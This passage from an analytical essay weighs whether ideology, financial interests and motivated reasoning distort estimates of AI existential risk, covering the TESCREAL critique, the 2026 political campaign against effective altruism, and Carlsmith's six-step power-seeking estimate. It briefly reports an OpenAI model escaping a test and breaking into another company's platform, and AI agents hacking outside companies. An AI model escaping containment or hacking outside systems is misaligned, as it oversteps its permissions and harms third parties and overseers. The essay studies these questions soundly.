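Torres has made the thesis broader and harsher over time. In *TESCREAL*, a later reference entry, Torres calls the bundle a "movement", adds nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism to its roots, and writes that the AGI race emerged to fulfill a "cosmic mission". This goes further than the 2024 paper, which conceded that many participants don't share the worldview. By September 2026, in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres was calling effective altruism a "dangerous cult" and Anthropic "basically an EA organization". Torres counts Dario Amodei among the earliest effective altruists, although Scribner reports that Amodei has never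 identified as one.

Much of that article is about the movement's conduct. Torres compares its leaders to televangelists, who preach modesty and live in luxury, and mentions an $18.5 million English estate that the Centre for Effective Altruism's umbrella organization bought without telling most members. Facts like these are a good reason to be careful about giving the movement money, but they have no bearing on what an advanced AI system would do.

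The resemblance to religion is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any warning about a preventable disaster resembles religion in the same way. Campaigners against nuclear weapons also describe a possible end of the world, a better future and a duty to act before it is too late. Ozy Brennan, a writer close to the effective altruism movement, makes a similar objection in the magazine article *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, pointing out that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933. Brennan sees nothing sinister in this.

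A religious comparison would be stronger if it showed that believers ignore evidence. Yudkowsky once predicted that the singularity would come in 2025, and that mistake is relevant to judging his current forecasts. His critics acknowledge that he has also changed his mind on the main question. He first wanted to speed up superintelligence and later decided that it would probably kill everyone.

Sigal Samuel tells that story in an essay for Vox, *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*. Samuel was reading Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* alongside work by people who consider AI a normal technology, like electricity or the internet. Yudkowsky has put the chance of doom from superintelligence at 99.5%, and Soares above 95%. Samuel found each side convincing while reading it but could not hold both views at once, as with the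 drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit.

Samuel concluded that the two sides have different worldviews, each made up of basic assumptions, ways of interpreting evidence, ways of making predictions, and values. Because these parts support one another, a reader can miss a faulty one and find the whole story more plausible than it is. Although the essay's headline is aimed only at the "doomers", the analysis applies equally to people who expect AI to be normal. Samuel advises readers to take each story apart and check the pieces. That means weighing the arguments, so calling a position a worldview is only a reason to examine it carefully.

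### Whether the bundle is one thing

Brennan agrees with Gebru and Torres about more than the article's title suggests. Many people in Silicon Valley do share assumptions that outsiders would find strange, such as that human minds are not special, that the future will get very odd very soon, and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections, free speech and equality before the law. "Liberal democracy" is a useful name for what the two parties share, and "TESCREAL" can be useful in the same way.

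Brennan argues that it is a mistake to treat the premises of a conversation as the beliefs of everyone in it. An effective altruist may worry about AI but reject both transhumanism and space settlement. It would be the same mistake to call all American politicians "liberal democrats" and then blame each of them for the other party's policies. This objection applies better to Torres's popular articles than to the 2024 paper, which includes the caveat about people who don't share the views.

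Torres has answered people who dislike the acronym by pointing to other writers who found the same worldview and gave it other names. According to Maréchal, Adam Becker calls it "the ideology of technological salvation", and Douglas Rushkoff calls it "The Mindset". This is a fair reply to the charge that Torres and Gebru invented the pattern. It doesn't help decide who fits the pattern, and critics of the industry disagree about this. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) lists Geoffrey Hinton with Bostrom and Yudkowsky as "cyberlibertarians" who warn about existential risk, but Gebru said in 2023 that Hinton had not been part of the bundle.

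Brennan also thinks that Torres has misidentified the disagreement. Torres worries that longtermists neglect climate change because they care so much about the distant future. In Brennan's account, Ord gives climate change a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing human extinction and AI a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. If both would destroy the same future, the number of future people cancels out of the comparison. AI comes out a hundred times worse whether that number is zero or 10<sup>58</sup>, provided that effort removes the same share of each risk. Brennan concludes that the dispute is about facts and that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it".

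That is right for a comparison of two extinction risks, but climate change will also harm a great many people without killing everyone. These harms matter a lot to someone who counts only the living, but they are almost negligible compared with 10<sup>58</sup> future lives. So philosophy does affect how AI ranks against climate change as a whole, and against malaria or poverty.

Another reply applies the critics' historical method to the critics themselves. A writer on an effective altruism forum argued that Gebru and Torres's language about paradise and apocalypse comes from twentieth-century theological disputes over whether history progresses toward a Christian golden age. The writer traced these disputes back to Catholic and royalist Anglican attacks on Calvinism, and gave the critics' tradition an acronym longer than TESCREAL. Some readers asked whether the post was satire, and one asked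 how to check whether any of it was true. The writer had cited almost no sources, and promised to do better.

The post cites no sources, so it fails as history, but it shows how easy it is to write a genealogy of this kind. Proving that Torres's suspicion of technological progress came from seventeenth-century royalists would not affect how safe AGI is.

### One worldview, opposite forecasts

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is one of the few people who have used the label for themselves. Torres (2023) noted in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that Andreessen's Twitter profile once included the word "TESCREAList". Andreessen believes that AI will be the most beneficial invention in history and that people who delay it will be responsible for the deaths it could have prevented. Gebru and Torres place him in the same tradition as Yudkowsky, who believes that AI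 built with anything like present knowledge will wipe out humanity.

Torres's answer, given at the 2023 event, is that accelerationists and doomers share one vision of the future, which includes digital minds, immortality and the settlement of space. In Torres's view, they differ mainly in how likely they think AGI is to kill everyone.

This answer preserves the claim about common origins but removes most of what a skeptic would want from the thesis, because on Torres's own account the worldview does not determine how probable a catastrophe is. Yudkowsky's career is an example. He wanted superintelligence when he was optimistic, and he told Samuel that humanity still has no way to colonize the galaxies without it. His vision of the future stayed much the same while his estimate of the danger went from low to nearly certain, so something other than the vision must have changed his estimate.

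Torres has a better argument against one version of the fear. In Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, Torres asks why anyone who rejects the utopia should care about existential risk as longtermists usually define it. Like Cremer and Kemp's criticism of Bostrom's definition, this argument barely applies to the fear of extinction itself.

### What a shared ancestry might still explain

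A worldview could affect Ord's estimate of the chance that AGI arrives without affecting his estimate of the chance of catastrophe if it does. Suppose Erik and Fay both grew up reading transhumanist mailing lists, and Gus has never heard of such lists.

| | Very powerful AI arrives this century | It causes a catastrophe if it arrives | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erik, an accelerationist | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
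| Fay, a doomer | 90% | 95% | 85.5% |
| Gus, an outsider | 10% | 20% | 2% |

Erik and Fay's shared background helps explain their matching numbers in the first column, but it doesn't help predict the last column, where Gus, an outsider, falls between them. If a critic showed that their background inflated the first number and that 10% would have been reasonable, both of their final estimates would be nine times too high, including that of Erik, a skeptic. Fay's would fall to 9.5%. If the catastrophe she has in mind would kill everyone, that is still far above the 1.25% break-even point for someone who counts only people now alive.

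The lineage most plausibly has this effect through the concept of intelligence. Gebru and Torres trace the bundle's preoccupation with IQ to first-wave eugenicists. Someone who thinks of intelligence as a single quantity that some people have more of than others will find it natural that a machine could have vastly more of it than anyone. Torres describes singularitarians as expecting an AI that towers over people as people tower over cockroaches. If there is no such quantity, that picture is misleading, and both the hope for such an AI and the fear of it lose some of their support.

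The case for AI risk doesn't depend entirely on the idea of general intelligence. A system much better than people at planning, persuasion and breaking into computers could be dangerous even if no single scale measured all three. Researchers can test each ability separately, and the results don't depend on what Galton or Huxley believed.

The other explanation for the matching numbers is that Erik and Fay are both responding to the same evidence about AI. The best check on this is people outside the bundle who came to expect powerful AI. The best-known are Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning. Torres remembers longtermists struggling for years to get researchers like them to take superintelligence seriously, but both are now among the most prominent people warning about it.

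Gebru explains this as a kind of conversion. She says that Bengio talked to Max Tegmark, who heads an organization that campaigns on existential risk, and was suddenly in "full-blown Doomer mode". She links Hinton's change of mind to his former student Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI. She also cites Kyunghyun Cho, a respected AI researcher who once worked under Bengio and blames effective altruism for the doomer narrative.

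Conversations like these spread both ideologies and good arguments among scientists, so the fact that Bengio talked to Tegmark fits either explanation. The timing slightly favors the explanation that evidence persuaded these researchers, because the movement had been making its case for years with little success and they came around as language models were improving quickly. An explanation by conversion also has to allow that someone could become concerned for good reasons, because if every outsider who starts to worry counts as a convert, no outsider could ever be evidence against the thesis.

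Torres's own views are also awkward for the TESCREAL thesis. Years after losing faith in the techno-utopian future, Torres wrote that if technology keeps developing at its current rate, a global catastrophe is almost certainly a matter of time. Brennan quotes the passage and notes that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one.

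## The argument from interests and power

Gebru and Torres look at where the concern about AI came from. Other critics argue that people believe in an AI catastrophe, or keep talking about one, because doing so brings someone money or power. In Geuss's terms, this criticism is functional if it concerns only the effects of the warnings, and genetic if it claims that the benefits explain why people issue them.

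### Who is supposed to benefit

Some critics say that the warnings benefit companies that sell AI. A warning that AI could kill everyone is also a claim that AI is enormously powerful, which these companies need investors and customers to believe. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, jokes that a technology able to end civilization should be able to handle office email. Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), in Jacobin, calls such warnings "criti-hype", a term that Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it.

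In his October 2026 essay *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the AI industry imposed the story of human extinction on public debate. He says Silicon Valley promoted a myth of brilliant men whose machines nobody else can understand, so successfully that it now seems to believe the myth too.

None of these writers claims that the people warning about AI risk are lying. Serazio thinks the warnings help sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to, and Seymour doesn't doubt that the researchers are sincere. Ball wrote in an earlier article, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), that he doesn't consider the warnings "purely cynical marketing ploys".

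Another version of the argument is about regulation. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI executives with the tobacco executives of the 1950s, who answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. AI executives instead talk about future dangers. The article argues that in 2023, while European lawmakers were negotiating the AI Act, these warnings made discrimination and deepfakes look minor and let companies present themselves as the only ones able to control what they had made. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, also argues that such warnings distract people from harms that AI already causes.

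Others suspect that large companies want strict rules because small competitors could not afford to follow them. *Palantir CEO Says AI Apocalypse Hype Is Mostly About Dodging Liability* (Novak, 2026) reports that Alex Karp, the chief executive of the software company Palantir, believes companies like Anthropic want the government to cap what they owe when their models go wrong. Ball sees a similar benefit for companies in the way people describe accidents. When an OpenAI model escaped a test and broke into another company's platform, news reports said it had "gone rogue", although the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards and left it a route to the internet.

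A third group of critics blames a network of donors and activists. In November 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI czar, claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the American public's distrust of AI. Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of organizations concerned with existential risk from AI. Weiss-Blatt found that a few donors close to effective altruism had given more than $1 billion to such work. They include Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried. Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave by far the most.

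*The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (Sankar, 2026), an essay for The Free Press, focuses more on power. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, writes that effective altruists want to restrict Americans' access to the most important technology of the century, and that their institutions are financing "a struggle over who controls the future". He compares them to Lenin's vanguard, a small group that claimed special insight into the future and the right to make everyone else comply. Cremer and Kemp also object to a small group deciding for everyone. That objection is a reason to involve more people in decisions about AI, whether the risk is high or low.

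### The campaign of September 2026

Sankar's essay appeared during a US government campaign against effective altruism and fears of AI, and shortly after an AI researcher resigned. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, 27, who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry because both companies were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they are under, but not fake. Coxon also said that researchers who see the hazards carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

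Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed the next day. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk also called for slower development, after a series of incidents in which AI agents hacked outside companies.

Sacks and the other hosts of the podcast *All-In* suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reports that they linked it to the coming elections and to the growing threat from open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and run. On September 14, Trump also called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy" and listed them with climate change and the Russia investigation as hoaxes. He asked why chief executives would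 seek rules that could cripple their own companies. The same day, he phoned the podcast's Los Angeles conference while Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, was on stage, and told the audience that robots would not take over.

The Pentagon joined in that week, posting the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military to submit. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes how the administration cast effective altruists as the enemy.

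A memo about Dario Amodei began to circulate in the White House the following week. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that an outside political adviser to Trump wrote it. The memo claims that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and names Amodei among the people who built the movement's network. Under the heading "The Anthropic knot", it also lists his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, and her husband, who once led a philanthropy that funds AI safety. According to the memo, the movement puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and hypothetical future people over the living.

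Even if all of this were accurate, it would support only the open-values thesis. A person who cares too much about shrimp can still be right about how likely an AI catastrophe is. Anthropic's leaders instead answered that they are not effective altruists, and Amodei has also promoted AI's benefits. Open Philanthropy had given Sacks a more direct answer the year before, when a spokesperson said that AI could greatly speed up science and economic growth but also carried unprecedented risks, and that leaders across the political spectrum agreed.

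The campaign's tone changed on September 29, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact that calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called the pact "morally binding", and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) confirms that it is voluntary. Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility", while Amodei said the accord was only "a start".

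### What each version predicts

The three versions make different predictions about who issues warnings, who pays and who gains.

| Version | Who should be warning | Who pays | Who gains | Effect on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Companies that sell AI, especially when they need money | Investors and customers | Those companies | Faster |
| Regulation | The largest companies | Smaller rivals, or people whom AI already harms | The largest companies | Slower for rivals, little change for leaders |
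| Funded network | Organizations that depend on a few donors | The donors | The network, which gains control | Slower |

The advertising version of the argument is right that some sellers issue warnings. Anthropic's leaked prospectus, the document a company gives people who may buy its shares, described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But this is weak evidence that the warnings are advertising, because US law requires companies to tell investors about serious risks, and a company whose leaders sincerely feared a catastrophe would have to include much the same sentence.

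The advertising version doesn't predict how other sellers behave. Huang and Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, are trying to spread a more positive message about AI because a growing number of people dislike it. If talk of extinction were good for sales, they would have as much reason to use it as Amodei does. Companies also leave it out of their paid advertising. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. A defender of the advertising version could answer that talk of extinction is aimed at investors, not at the consumers who see commercials. But Curi and Caputo report that the political attacks on Amodei, which his warnings helped to provoke, worried investors before his company's share sale.

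Some people who warn about AI risk also have nothing to sell. Hinton left Google before speaking out, and Coxon left the industry. Ball himself mentions that Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, years before ChatGPT. It's more plausible that the industry later found the fear useful than that it invented it as an advertisement. Ball's claim that the industry set the terms of the debate is compatible with this, but his word "imposed" is too strong for an idea that outsiders were already promoting.

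Kayser-Bril supports the regulation version of the argument mostly with the order of events. In March 2023, Musk and other executives signed an open letter calling for a pause in training new language models, and none of them paused. By that September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was repeating the language of a second open letter, on extinction, and praising voluntary rules that US companies had designed. A few months later she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. This sequence fits Kayser-Bril's account, but also fits ordinary lobbying by companies that wanted weaker rules for other reasons. Kayser-Bril doubts that executives planned the strategy together and thinks they more likely noticed that the story worked.

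The comparison with other industries can also support the opposite conclusion. Kayser-Bril observes that the nuclear industry always played down the risk of accidents. If exaggerating the danger of one's own product were a good way to avoid regulation, tobacco and nuclear companies would probably have discovered this over the decades, but they played down the danger instead.

The 2026 accord gives the regulation version mixed support. After weeks of alarm the companies got self-regulation, as Kayser-Bril would predict. However, the administration had opposed binding rules from the start, and the company leader best known for warnings wanted to go further. The accord also counts against the idea that the warnings are meant to shut out competitors, since it places no duties on companies that didn't sign it. One form of the regulation version predicts that companies will ask for weak rules and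 the other predicts that they will ask for strict ones, so a critic has to choose one before looking at what the companies ask for.

### What the donors' money bought

The funding Sacks describes is real and is the best-supported part of the network version of the argument. A few donors pay for much of the field, so a hundred organizations that share a donor don't provide a hundred independent judgments. If the donor supports only groups that take the risk seriously, the groups' agreement mostly shows what the donor already believed.

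The money doesn't show that the belief is false, or that people hold it because donors paid them to. People who fear a catastrophe will give money to prevent one. The sums are also small compared with the industry's own funding. In September 2026, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in a single private funding round, thirty times what Weiss-Blatt counted for all the donors.

Sacks's main evidence that the money changed public opinion was a survey in which 83% of people in China but only 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in many ways besides how much effective altruists spend there. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which the billionaires don't talk about. If he is right, the campaign Sacks describes either failed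 to get its message across or was not the main cause of the distrust.

The donors have also put money into the companies they supposedly want to restrain. According to Scribner, Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and effective altruists were among Anthropic's early funders. Torres expects Anthropic's share sale to bring the effective altruism movement billions of dollars. These ties have led to a criticism nearly opposite to that of Sacks, who in 2025 accused Open Philanthropy of turning the public against AI. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. Naked Capitalism's *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) accused fellows whom Open Philanthropy supported of steering Congress toward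 policies that favor Silicon Valley.

Some of this conflict disappears if the effects changed over time. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) argues that activists who wanted to slow AI down have only sped it up. The founding of OpenAI and Anthropic supports this, since both companies began partly as responses to the danger. The warnings of 2026 could still slow AI down if they lead to binding rules.

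But if early warnings sped AI up against the wishes of the people who issued them, that effect can't have been their motive. A donor who owns shares in Anthropic and pays for campaigns to regulate it has interests on both sides, so a critic can find a selfish motive for whatever that donor does next. To test the interest argument, the critic would have to predict the donor's behavior in a case where profit and fear of AI would lead to different choices.

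### The interests of the accusers

The people who make the network version of the argument have interests too. Sacks runs a venture capital firm, Craft Ventures, and has long favored leaving technology unregulated. Karp and Sankar are senior executives of Palantir, which sells AI software to the US military and could lose money if rules limited military use of AI. Yet in the same week, one of them described a maneuver to avoid liability and the other a quasi-Leninist movement. Curi and Caputo quote a Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company, and who called effective altruists' beliefs "crazy" and dismissed their claims about AI safety.

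The administration's interests are political as well as economic. Nolan and Forlini report that officials feared losing ground to China and worried that slower AI development could bring down the stock market. They describe the attacks on effective altruism as an attempt to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it led to legislation. Basu adds that Trump had come to see the AI boom as his own achievement and the safety warnings as an attempt to deny him his place in history.

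Critics on the other side have less money at stake. Ball, Seymour and Kayser-Bril have no obvious financial reason to play down AI risk. However, Kayser-Bril works for AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns about present harms, a cause that competes with warnings of extinction for lawmakers' attention.

If a financial interest were enough to dismiss a claim about AI risk, readers could dismiss Sacks's claim as well as Amodei's, and they would know no more about the probability of a catastrophe than before either spoke. Most skeptical researchers are neither officials nor investors, so their motives are a separate matter. Interests do give readers a reason to check some claims more carefully, especially those that only the interested party can verify, such as a company's statement about the results of its private safety tests. Arguments about what superintelligence would do mostly do not belong in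 this group, because anyone can examine their steps.

### Costly action as evidence

People often answer the argument from interests by pointing to what those who warn have given up. An action is good evidence of sincerity if someone who was pretending would be much less likely to take it. Suppose that one in ten researchers who fear a catastrophe would resign over it, compared with one in a hundred who only claim to fear it. If an observer initially thinks a researcher is equally likely to be sincere or pretending, a resignation makes the odds ten to one in favor of sincerity, a probability of about 91%.

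A researcher's resignation over AI risk isn't evidence that a catastrophe is more probable. People act on what they believe, so sincere researchers would be just as likely to resign if their fear were mistaken as if it were correct. People have died for religions that contradict one another, and at least some of those people must have been wrong.

Sincerity does matter indirectly when a witness has information that others lack. A researcher who trained models at two leading companies might have seen results that the public has not, and listeners have more reason to trust a report of them from someone who gains nothing by it. Coxon seems to have offered little such information. When CNN asked him how AI could lead to extinction, he pointed to the OpenAI hacking incident, which was already public knowledge. Ball remarked that he could have told that story himself.

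Coxon's resignation does not weaken the advertising version of the argument as Ball, Serazio and Seymour present it, because they already accept that people like Coxon are sincere. The resignation is evidence only against the accusation of deliberate deception, which "hoax" and "psyop" usually imply.

Continuing to build AI is not good evidence of insincerity either. Seymour explains that someone could see a 10% chance of extinction and stay in the industry because they think careless people will build the technology if careful people don't. This reasoning conveniently lets them keep a well-paid job, but a sincere person could accept it too. It also applies to the executives who signed the 2023 letter and didn't pause. They could want everyone to stop and still see little point in stopping alone, much as a country can support a disarmament treaty without disarming first.

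Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". At the time, the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. If OpenAI can still raise that much privately, the delay is a smaller sacrifice than it seems, and only weak evidence of how much the company's leaders fear a catastrophe.

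A pause in training would be harder to judge. Suppose a leading AI company put off training its next model for six weeks to improve its security. In a close race, that could mean lost customers and a smaller lead, which a purely cynical company would avoid unless it expected to gain a valuable reputation for caution. The strength of the delay as evidence against cynicism would therefore depend on how much the company actually lost, which outsiders couldn't easily measure.

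If rivals kept working in the meantime, the pause might barely postpone the arrival of dangerous AI. That would support the researchers who see little point in stopping alone. But the company would give up just as much by pausing, and a large sacrifice is evidence that its leaders mean what they say, even if it achieves almost nothing.

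## How values could change a probability estimate

People who sincerely fear an AI catastrophe, or dismiss the possibility, may still have reached that view partly because of their values. The distortion thesis claims that this has happened, so a critic who defends it has to explain how a wish or a moral view could change a probability estimate. It could do so through motivated reasoning, the selection of people who join and stay in a field, deference to colleagues, or greater attention to some scenarios than others. All four can lower an estimate as well as raise it.

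### Motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence in a way that favors a conclusion one wants, for reasons unrelated to its truth. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) distinguished accuracy goals, where people want the right answer, whatever it is, from directional goals, where they want a particular answer. People with a directional goal look for a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and they accept the conclusion they want only if they find one. Their search is biased because they remember the facts and rules that help their case. They don't notice that a different goal would have brought other facts to mind, so the resulting belief seems objective to them.

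In one of Kunda's studies, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of it, and so had something to lose if the claim was true, found the article less convincing than women who drank little. Men showed no such difference, although they presumably had the same background beliefs about caffeine, and women showed it only when the article described the danger as serious.

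Vague terms make it easier for people to reach the conclusion they want. For example, people are more likely to rate themselves above average on traits they can define to suit themselves, such as sensitivity, than on precisely defined ones. The debate about AI has many vague terms, and there are plausible arguments for both high and low estimates.

Motivated reasoning could bias estimates of AI risk in either direction. People tend to judge desirable events more likely, and hardly anyone wants an AI catastrophe, so the simplest prediction is that they underestimate the danger. In a 1951 experiment that Kunda describes, children guessed whether they would draw a picture card from a pack. More of them expected a picture when it would win them a point than when it would lose them one, although they knew how many pictures the pack contained. But a high estimate of AI risk can also give people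 things they want, such as a reason to think their work is important. In two experiments from the 1960s, people who had put a lot of effort into preparing for a test, or expected to, thought they were more likely to have to take it. A researcher who has spent ten years preparing for a dangerous superintelligence is in a similar position.

In one of those experiments, the groups differed when they rated their own chances on a six-point scale, but they gave similar percentages for people in their situation in general. Kunda suggests that the motive changed what the percentage meant to them. If so, values could affect whether a person calls a 3% chance remote or alarming without changing the estimate itself.

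In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio describes a motive for low estimates of AI risk. He had read a 2019 book on the danger by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and followed its argument, but he kept "looking the other way" and felt good about his research. He writes that taking the danger seriously means questioning the value of one's own work, and that people would rather find a comforting argument. He changed his mind after ChatGPT and GPT-4. He had expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries, but by August 2023 he was 90% confident that it would take between 5 and 20 years.

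This account fits Gebru's story of a sudden conversion less well than it fits the view that evidence persuaded Bengio. But it is Bengio's own account, and according to Kunda's theory, people can't see the bias in their own search. Bengio says he probably still has biases and asks people on both sides to look for theirs.

*Bayesian or biased?* found that, in the political cases it examined, people who scored higher on a test of analytic thinking ended up closer to the beliefs an unbiased reader would have reached. This is some evidence against the possibility that intelligent people are especially good at finding justifications for what they want to believe.

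### Who joins a field and whom they trust

Selection can make a group's estimates unrepresentative even if every member reasons perfectly. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report written at Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. A year later he raised it to more than 10%. He acknowledged that the friends and colleagues he talks to most about these issues are "heavily selected for being concerned about them". He expected this to influence his thinking in ways that were unrelated to the truth and hard for him to correct. In a footnote he warned readers that he is subject to the same selection, since he chose to work on existential risk and to write the report.

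To see how large the effect could be, suppose 1,000 computer scientists have all weighed the evidence without bias, and 800 put the risk at 1% while 200 put it at 20%, for an average of 4.8%. If 1% of the less worried group and 30% of the more worried group take jobs in AI safety, that field has 68 members, whose average estimate is about 18%. If half of the less worried group and a tenth of the more worried group take jobs building AI, those 420 people average about 1.9%. A journalist who interviewed only one of these fields would misjudge what the 1,000 think. Resignations like Coxon's add to the effect, since each one leaves the remaining staff a little less worried on average.

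These scientists choose whether to enter the field based on their estimates. When people choose based on their values, the effect on the field's average estimate can be the opposite. Carla and Ben both put the risk at 0.1%, but only Carla has a reason to work on AI safety, because she counts future people. The more people like Carla a field attracts, the lower its average estimate will be. A large number of longtermists in AI safety is therefore not, by itself, a reason to think the field's estimates are too high.

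Selection determines whose opinions a newcomer hears, though it doesn't change anyone's mind. Deferring to colleagues is often sensible, because they may know things the newcomer doesn't, and many forecasters treat a peer's change of mind as evidence. But a newcomer who defers can count the same judgment more than once. Suppose Hana, a new researcher, thinks the risk is 2% and her five colleagues all say 14%. She averages the six numbers and gets 12%. If all five took their number from the same report, she has counted one judgment five times, and she should have averaged 2% and 14% to get 8%. If her colleagues had all adopted an eminent skeptic's 0.1%, the same mistake would have given her about 0.4% instead of about 1%. Bengio recalls that before 2023 he accepted the arguments AI researchers commonly gave for dismissing the risk.

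Values affect whom people trust, and therefore whom they defer to. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, point out that people tend to find a source credible when it shares their beliefs. Distrust can even reverse a message's effect, because a listener who thinks a speaker is well informed but has opposing interests may reasonably move away from the speaker's view. For example, someone convinced that AI executives use talk of extinction as advertising could become less worried after hearing a new warning from one of them.

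### Attention to some scenarios

Cremer and Kemp suspect that what researchers imagine affects their estimates, and Carlsmith's report gives this some support. He writes that his central estimate varies between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he has in mind. That is a tenfold difference with no new evidence. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the low end of that range falls below the 1.25% break-even point for someone who counts only people now alive, so in some moods that person might not rank AI safety first.

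The way a forecaster divides up a question also directs attention. Carlsmith multiplied six probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

1. People will be able to build AI systems that plan, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (65%).
2. They will have strong incentives to do so (80%).
3. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
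4. Some systems in use will seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity is permanently powerless (40%).
6. That outcome will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

*65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% ≈ 5%*

People may hesitate to give any step a probability close to 100%, so adding steps tends to lower the final probability. Someone who gives 90% to each of ten steps gets 35%. If the right figure for each step was 99%, the answer should have been 90%. A skeptic who lists everything that has to go wrong before a catastrophe can therefore get a low number by making the list long. Asking for the final probability directly has the opposite fault, because it can hide how many things have to go wrong. Carlsmith, whose original estimate had six steps, also tried a version with three and others that asked about things going well, and got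 about the same answer. He doubted that this removed much bias, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the six steps.

Bengio first looked for ChatGPT's failures, and he found some. Within a month or two, he was more impressed by what it did well. A researcher who had kept collecting failures would have accumulated accurate observations without finding a reason to change their forecast.

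### What each route would leave behind

A critic who suspects one of these routes could look for its traces.

| Route | Trace if it raised estimates | Trace if it lowered them |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated reasoning | Concerned people find faults in reassuring studies that they overlook in alarming ones | Skeptical people find faults in alarming studies that they overlook in reassuring ones |
| Selection | People who work on AI safety were already worried when they joined | People who build AI were already unworried when they joined, and colleagues who become worried leave |
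| Deference | Newcomers' estimates rise toward the group's, without new evidence about AI | Newcomers' estimates fall toward the group's, without new evidence about AI |
| Attention | Estimates rise after people work through a detailed story of disaster | Estimates fall after people work through a detailed list of obstacles to disaster |

To tell selection from deference, a critic needs to know what people believed before they joined as well as afterwards.

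Uneven fault-finding is harder to interpret. Kunda describes a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of capital punishment read two studies, one finding that it deters crime and the other that it doesn't. Participants were more critical of the methods of the study that contradicted their view, and after reading both, the two sides had moved further apart. This looks like motivated reasoning, but Kunda warns that prior beliefs could also explain it. Someone who has good reason to think a claim is false should look harder for mistakes in a study that supports it.

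### Why bias is hard to see from outside

Bayes' rule is the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, and it shows how much prior beliefs matter. It is simplest with odds:

*new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio*

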